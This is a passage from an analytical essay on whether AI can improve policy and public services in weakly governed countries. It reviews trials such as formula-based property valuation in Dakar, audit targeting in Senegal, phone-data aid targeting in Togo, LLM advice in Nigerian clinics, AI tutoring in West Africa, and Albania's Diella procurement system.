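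The chances are rarely independent, though. If a general or a party boss would veto any reform in 60% of cases, the chance that one of fifty designs succeeds is at most 37%, which is still nine times the 4% chance with two. The larger difficulty is telling which of the fifty is acceptable. A minister can seriously attempt perhaps two in a term, so if the model ranks the designs no better than chance, the minister is back at 4%.

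The argument depends on how well a model can judge a country's politics. Vivalt cites a 2026 study which found that AI forecasts world events roughly as well as the best human forecasters. This is encouraging, but forecasters can use polls and news reports to answer questions about elections and wars. Predicting whether the army would accept a devaluation, or which union leader would settle for a pension, depends on private knowledge, and the people who have it may gain by hiding it. China's planners, for example, learned about illegal grain sales by noticing them in the villages.

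A model could gather some of this information, for example by interviewing thousands of farmers by phone in their own languages. People might tell a machine things they would not tell an official, or they might hold back because they assume the government is listening. No trial has tested whether AI advice raises the share of reforms that governments adopt and keep. Until one does, it is reasonable to expect AI to help most where a minister wants a reform and knows who opposes it but hasn't found a design the opponents would accept.

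### Good advice for a leader with bad aims

The same search could help a leader who cares little about the public and wants to reward allies or weaken opponents, and such a leader may gain more from it than a reformer does. In the first invented state, perfect advice raised the gain from 3% to only 12% of what was possible, because politics and weak offices still got in the way. A leader who wants to hand contracts to friends needs no persuading, so *c* is set at 1, and a small loyal office can do the work, so *d* is set at 0.8. Perfect advice then raises that leader's gain from 22% to 80% of what is possible.

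The comparison exaggerates the danger if such leaders already had the advice they needed. Rulers have usually known a good deal about who their friends and enemies are. Siaka Stevens, for example, used jobs and favours to win support in Sierra Leone without AI. If *a* and *b* are already 0.9 for this kind of scheme, perfect advice raises the gain only from 65% to 80%.

Rethink Priorities is more concerned about surveillance, which needs a great deal of labour as well as advice. Suppose a ruler can keep a restless district quiet by building clinics for $10 million or by monitoring and arresting its organisers for $15 million, and chooses the clinics because they cost less. If AI then cuts the cost of the clinics by a fifth, to $8 million, and the cost of surveillance by two-thirds, to $5 million, the ruler switches to surveillance and the district loses its clinics. Rethink Priorities adds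 that automation may make rulers less dependent on their people's work, and so less interested in educating them.

Rulers who need growth to survive, as those of South Korea and Taiwan did, would still have reason to use AI for the public's benefit. Elsewhere, AI companies can refuse some requests, and Rethink Priorities suggests studying rules that would give helpful institutions more access than harmful ones. Such rules would be hard to apply to open models, which a government can run on its own machines. The rules might also deny advice to officials trying to improve schools or water supplies under a bad president. Much of the good that outside advisers do in badly governed countries depends on such officials.

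## AI in tax offices, clinics, schools and procurement

A minister who follows an AI model's advice still needs staff in tax offices, clinics and schools to carry it out. A stronger claim for AI is that it could do or check some of that work, so that weak administration would hold back good policy less. In the first invented state, raising the share of the gain that survives delivery from 40% to 80% would double the expected gain, from about 3% to about 7% of what is possible. With perfect advice as well, the gain would reach 24%, compared with 12% from perfect advice alone. Several governments have tried such systems, and researchers have compared some of them with the officials who did the work before.

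### Valuing houses in Dakar

Senegal taxes owners on the yearly rent that their property would fetch on the market. The tax administration has almost no records of rents, so its staff used to visit each property, ask the occupants and make an estimate. In *Discretion versus algorithms* (2026), Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr tested a formula against these estimates during the first digital property census in the capital, Dakar. A lottery divided 94 neighbourhoods, with more than 41,600 properties, into two groups. In one, officials used their own judgement. In the other, they recorded eighteen features visible from the street, such as the state of the fence, and the formula produced a value:

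log(value) = constant + β × log(built area) + γ × floors + features + neighbourhood.

The built area is the building's ground area, measured from satellite images, times its number of floors. The neighbourhood term is higher in expensive districts. Knebelmann and colleagues estimated the weights from the values that licensed property assessors gave to 4,916 properties, and checked the formula on properties left out of the estimation. They also tested a simpler formula without the features officials recorded.

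The table compares the three methods, using assessors' values for 2,289 properties as the correct answer. The law sets a rate of 8.6% for the most expensive properties.

| Method | Average error, compared with officials | Tax due on the most valuable fifth, as a share of rent |
|---|---|---|
| Officials' judgement | – | 1.7% |
| Formula with features recorded by officials | 45% smaller | 5.2% |
| Formula without them | 56% smaller | 6.6% |

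Officials undervalued expensive properties so badly that owners of the cheapest fifth of properties owed a higher rate, 3.8%, than owners of expensive ones. The simpler formula did best because officials often recorded property features wrongly, even though the fuller formula had fitted the assessors' data better.

The evidence points to ignorance rather than bribery as the cause of the low values. When officials valued properties from photographs, with nothing to gain, they undervalued the expensive ones in the same way. They also gave the same property a value 31% lower when the researchers described its owner as retired. The officials were temporary staff with four days of training, while the assessors charged ten times as much per day, so the formula in effect applied the assessors' scarce skill across the city. Officials still had some advantage with the cheapest properties, especially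 when they met the owner.

The simpler formula raised the tax that owners owed by 68%, but payments rose by only 15%. If both figures cover the same properties, the share of their tax that owners paid fell by about a third. A separate agency delivers the bills and collects the money, and only about a quarter of owners paid anything. Even under the formula, owners of the most valuable fifth of properties paid an average of 0.5% of rental value, compared with 0.21% under the officials' valuations. The formula was still worthwhile because it cut the cost of valuing a property by more than two thirds. The government's net gain rose from about $49 to $65 per property.

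Knebelmann and colleagues expect little political resistance, since about half of the owners they surveyed preferred that the region use the formula. Owners of expensive properties liked it most, although it raised their bills the most. But many of these owners were not paying, and they might like the formula less if the treasury began to seize property.

Property valuations were less accurate in Kananga, which had less data. The Congolese city, where the experiment on lower tax rates took place, had been charging each property one of two flat fees. Bergeron, Fournier and colleagues (2023), in *Using Machine Learning to Create a Property Tax Roll*, examined whether a model could value every property instead. Government surveyors had visited 1,654 of the city's 48,000 properties to provide examples for the model, according to *Using Machine Learning and Computer Vision to Increase Property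 Tax Collection*, a project page from the tax research centre ICTD. Knebelmann and colleagues cite an average error of about 70% for the Congolese model, compared with 35% for their own simpler formula. Only about half of the Congolese predictions came within 50% of the correct value, which for a house worth $1,000 means between $500 and $1,500.

The models that used photographs did worse, and the best of them put only 9% of properties within 20% of the surveyors' value. Bergeron and colleagues still conclude that simple methods can produce a usable tax roll when a government can afford only a few visits. This is plausible, because even a rough valuation could be fairer than two flat fees. But comparing the models' estimates with surveyors' values does not show whether owners would pay the resulting bills.

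### Choosing which firms to audit

Senegal's tax administration also tried an algorithm on a harder task, choosing which firms to audit, and its inspectors did better. For *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (2025), Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues had inspectors choose half of the firms in the yearly audit programme and a formula that scored each firm's risk choose the other half. Inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the audits that the formula chose. Those audits uncovered 47% less evasion, cost more relative to the evasion they found, and did not reduce corruption.

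The size of the shortfall is less certain than its direction. Another 2025 version of the study put it at 89%, although the replication package (2026) keeps 47%. Part of the shortfall may reflect audits that inspectors never did. If they carried out 70% of their own cases and 53% of the formula's, they would find 24% less evasion in the formula's cases even if both sets were equally good.

The two Senegalese trials used the same tax administration, so its general weakness cannot explain why the formula did better than the people it replaced in one trial and worse in the other. One difference is that the property formula replaced temporary staff who estimated rents and knew little about expensive properties, while the audit formula replaced skilled inspectors who knew their firms. The tasks also differed, because an assessor can value any house that the researchers pick, but a tax office learns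 how much a firm evades only by auditing it. The audit formula's designers therefore had no representative sample of correct answers to learn from and relied on international practice. Bachas and colleagues estimate that a machine-learning model would have done only moderately better.

Knebelmann and colleagues report that 80% of inspectors favoured using data to select audits. Inspectors may have skipped the formula's cases because those cases looked unpromising or because auditing them was unfamiliar work. Either way, a tax office that adopts an algorithm still needs its inspectors to act on the results.

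Managers' knowledge also mattered in Peru, where Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) studied the handling of environmental cases. When an automated system assigned cases in place of managers, the share that staff finished on time fell by 5 percentage points, because the system did not give complicated cases to experienced analysts as managers had. Suggesting a completion date for each case, a much simpler change, raised the share by about 4 points. A better system could match cases to analysts by difficulty and experience, but its designers would first have to notice that managers were doing this.

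### Finding poor households in Togo

During the Covid-19 pandemic, Togo's government wanted to send cash quickly to its poorest people, but it had no register of them. With academic researchers and the charity GiveDirectly, it used satellite images to find the poorest areas and mobile phone records to find the poorest people in them. Emily Aiken and colleagues describe the method in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022). They surveyed some phone users about their living standards, trained a model to recognise the calling patterns of poor people, and used it to rank the other subscribers by estimated poverty.

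The model would have missed 4 to 21% fewer poor people than the geographical rules the government had considered. It would have missed 9 to 35% more than a programme using a complete register of households, but Togo could not build a register in the middle of a pandemic, so the model was a reasonable substitute. It could not find people without phones, and it would probably become less accurate if people learned which calling patterns earned them money.

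In a later trial, reported in *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* (2023), Aiken and colleagues found that the cash improved food security and mental health, but they could not detect those gains from phone records alone. The records could help a government decide whom to pay, but it would still need surveys to find out whether the payments had helped.

J-PAL's *The Evidence Effect* describes the Togolese system as a quick and cost-effective way to deliver emergency aid. But it worked in unusually favourable circumstances. The government had already decided to pay, outsiders supplied much of the expertise, and people received the money through their phones, so few local officials could delay it or take a share.

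### Language models in clinics

AI models tend to do well on tests of medical knowledge. The Center for Global Development's *Why AI Is Eating the Policy World* reports that in a simulation in Rwanda, the best model scored 0.8 points higher than local general practitioners on every five-point scale. A health ministry would learn more from testing whether patients get better care when ordinary staff work with such a model.

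Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested language-model advice to health workers at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria. A health worker wrote a care plan for each patient, received comments from the model and could revise the plan. A physician at the clinic saw the same patient and wrote an independent plan, and laboratory tests checked for malaria, anaemia and urinary infections. The physician also judged the health worker's original and revised plans without knowing which was which.

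Health workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients and said they were very satisfied with the model's advice. But on average the revised plans were not significantly better at matching the physician's diagnosis or detecting the three conditions, and their ratings were not significantly higher. The health workers were only slightly more likely to follow suggestions that matched the physician's decision than suggestions that did not.

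Suppose the model suggests 100 changes, of which 60 would improve the plan and 40 would make it worse. Health workers who accept half of each kind make 30 improvements and 20 mistakes, a net gain of 10. If they were better at telling the two kinds apart, and accepted 80% of the good suggestions and 20% of the bad ones, the net gain would be 40. It would also be 40 if they still accepted half of everything but 90 of the 100 suggestions were good. A better model can therefore make up for staff who cannot judge its advice. Models have improved quickly, so the Nigerian result is weak evidence about what the newest ones would do.

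A Kenyan study looks more encouraging. The Center for Global Development reports that clinicians who used a language model as a safety net for several months made 14% fewer recommendations that posed critical risks to patients. Both studies may be right, because they measured different things. A tool that catches dangerous errors can be valuable even if it barely changes the average plan. If 50 of every 1,000 patients would otherwise get a dangerous recommendation, a 14% reduction would spare seven of them, and a study of average agreement with a physician could easily miss that.

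The way the studies judged care probably also explains some of the difference. In Nigeria, academic physicians who later reviewed a selected sample of cases thought the model had improved care for long-term risks. Neither the laboratory tests nor the assessments of physicians who had seen the patients showed an average improvement. A reviewer working from written notes may reward a thorough plan even when the diagnosis is wrong. If the Kenyan study relied on such reviews, it could have overstated the benefit. The clinics, their staff and the models also differed, and two studies are too few to show which difference mattered most.

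Abaluck and colleagues conclude that language-model support for front-line health workers is not yet a public health priority in poor and middle-income countries.

### AI tutors and extra lessons

Schools have produced the largest gains so far. The Center for Global Development summarises three trials.

| Country | Subject | Hours with the AI tutor | Gain in test scores (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
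| Nigeria (Edo State) | English | 13 | 0.23 |
| Ghana | Mathematics | 30 | 0.37 |
| Sierra Leone | Mathematics | 12 | 0.28 |

For comparison, the Kenyan charity's contract teachers raised scores by 0.18 over about a year and a half. But pupils with an AI tutor often got more lessons than the pupils they were compared with, and extra lessons usually help with or without AI. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025), by Martín De Simone and colleagues, describes a trial in Nigeria where students used the tutor after school with teachers guiding the sessions, while the comparison group had no extra classes. *Effective and Scalable Math Support* (2024), by Owen Henkel and colleagues, describes a trial in Ghana where pupils used a WhatsApp tutor for two half-hour sessions a week on top of their normal mathematics lessons. The Ghana trial covered only 11 schools.

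Both trials measured the combined effect of AI and more teaching time. To separate the two, researchers would need another group of pupils who got the same extra hours with a teacher or a textbook. If that group gained 0.15 and the AI group 0.23, then AI would account for 0.08 and the extra time for 0.15. J-PAL's *AI Evidence Playbook* (2026), a guide for governments and donors, recommends comparing AI with non-AI alternatives. The tutoring in Sierra Leone took place in class, so extra time is a less likely explanation there, provided that the comparison pupils spent those hours on ordinary mathematics lessons.

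If a school has no one to teach an extra hour, an AI tutor that does no better than a human one still gives pupils an hour they would not otherwise have had. This is the best argument that AI can ease a shortage of staff. Someone must still open the room, charge the devices and keep the pupils on task. A charity or research team can usually arrange this for a few schools, but the Kenyan ministry could not get the same results as World Vision even from ordinary teachers on identical contracts.

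### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella as a minister to oversee all public contracts, and promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption", according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025). Rama argued that nobody could bribe, threaten or do favours for a machine.

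Diella started in January 2025 as a chatbot, and it is still mostly used as one. The Kosovan news outlet Koha reports that it helps people apply for government services online and has yet to start assessing bids for contracts. Online applications could reduce petty corruption, since people who get a document through a website don't have to pay an official to find it.

Albania's National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built Diella, the country's AI minister, with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026). AKSHI also runs the rest of the state's digital systems and answers to the prime minister. Prosecutors accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. In August, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces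 corruption investigation* (2026) reported that authorities had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. At that point the agency's director and deputy director had been charged but not indicted. The contracts under suspicion did not include Diella's development.

Much of a tender can be corrupted outside the evaluation of bids. Prosecutors suspect that somebody kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew his appeals against AKSHI's tenders. An honest AI evaluator would score only the bids that remained. Officials can also write the requirements so that only one firm meets them. If a tender for office computers requires the supplier to have already equipped four ministries, and only one firm has, even an impartial evaluator will choose that firm.

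The government's newer plans partly address this. According to Kokonozi's *Rama* (2026), a report by the public broadcaster, Rama called on 17 November 2026 for procurement to have its own administration. In the speech, which appears in the government's Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, he said Diella would supervise the writing of technical requirements, the setting of price limits and the review of bids. It would also assemble each firm's documents from more than 40 public registers, so that firms would not have to. But he said that the government was ready to begin work on the new purchasing system and that Diella was "being prepared" for these tasks. According to the agency's introduction to the speech, people will still make the decisions.

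Fourteen months after the appointment, Albania had a useful chatbot and a plan for software to assist purchasing officials, but no AI minister that awarded contracts. The agency's separate announcement, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, gives the economy minister's target for AI in procurement as autumn of the following year.

Rama defended the existing system by noting that Albania awarded 2.4% of its contracts without open competition in the most recent year, down from 31% in 2012, and that 23% of its contracts had only one bidder, compared with 32.3% in the European Union. These figures are signs of progress, but they measure procedures and can miss collusion. A tender still has two bidders when the two firms have agreed in advance which of them will win. Software that compared prices and bidders across thousands of contracts might detect such agreements, but someone independent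 of the prime minister would have to receive the warnings and be able to act on them.

### Where AI helped, and on what scale

The Center for Global Development expects AI to enter public services from within, one task at a time, while schools, clinics and ministries remain public. It adds that AI solves neither political economy problems nor resource constraints. The trials mostly support this view, but they also suggest that AI can ease a shortage of a particular skill, even if it cannot repair a clinic's roof or make owners pay their tax bills. In Dakar, a formula replaced most of the visits that scarce and expensive experts would have had to make, and in West African schools software may have supplied lessons that no teacher was available to give.

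The systems that did well took on narrow tasks that a programme repeats thousands of times. Somebody could check their answers against a sample of better ones from licensed assessors, a household survey or a school test. They replaced people with little relevant knowledge, or did work that nobody had been doing. They did best at work that needed few further steps from reluctant staff. Senegal's audit formula lacked a good sample of answers, competed with experts and depended on inspectors to do the audits. The Nigerian clinics had good answers to check against, but the health workers who received the advice could not check it themselves.

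Much of this success owes little to recent advances in AI. Dakar's formula is a regression with a few inputs that an economist could have run decades ago, once satellite images were available. Its main cost was sending assessors to thousands of properties. Newer models could help more with reading documents, answering questions and tutoring, which a simple formula cannot do, but the evidence for these uses is more recent and more mixed. J-PAL's playbook says completed studies are still scarce, and it lists weak state capacity among the constraints on AI programmes.

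Governments use very few of these tools on a large scale. The Brazilian state of Espírito Santo gives all final-year students in its public high schools AI feedback on their essays, and more than 100,000 students now use the platform, according to J-PAL. But Espírito Santo is one state in a middle-income country, with working schools and teachers. FarmerChat, an AI adviser for farmers run by the organisation Digital Green, has answered more than 16 million questions in six countries. Because Digital Green runs it, it mostly bypasses weak government farm services instead of strengthening them. Three trials of its effects are still under way.

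None of the successful systems in these trials has yet become a lasting national programme that a low-capacity government runs with its own staff. Togo's payments are the closest to a national success in a low-capacity state, but they were an emergency programme that relied on outside researchers and money. Senegal's audit experiment covered an entire annual national programme, but officials did better than the formula. Senegal's property valuation may become the first lasting national programme of this kind, since the tax administration has adopted the digital tool and started work on extending the method nationwide. The expansion will need assessors to value a sample of properties in places with fewer rented homes than Dakar, and the treasury to collect more of the tax that owners owe under the formula.
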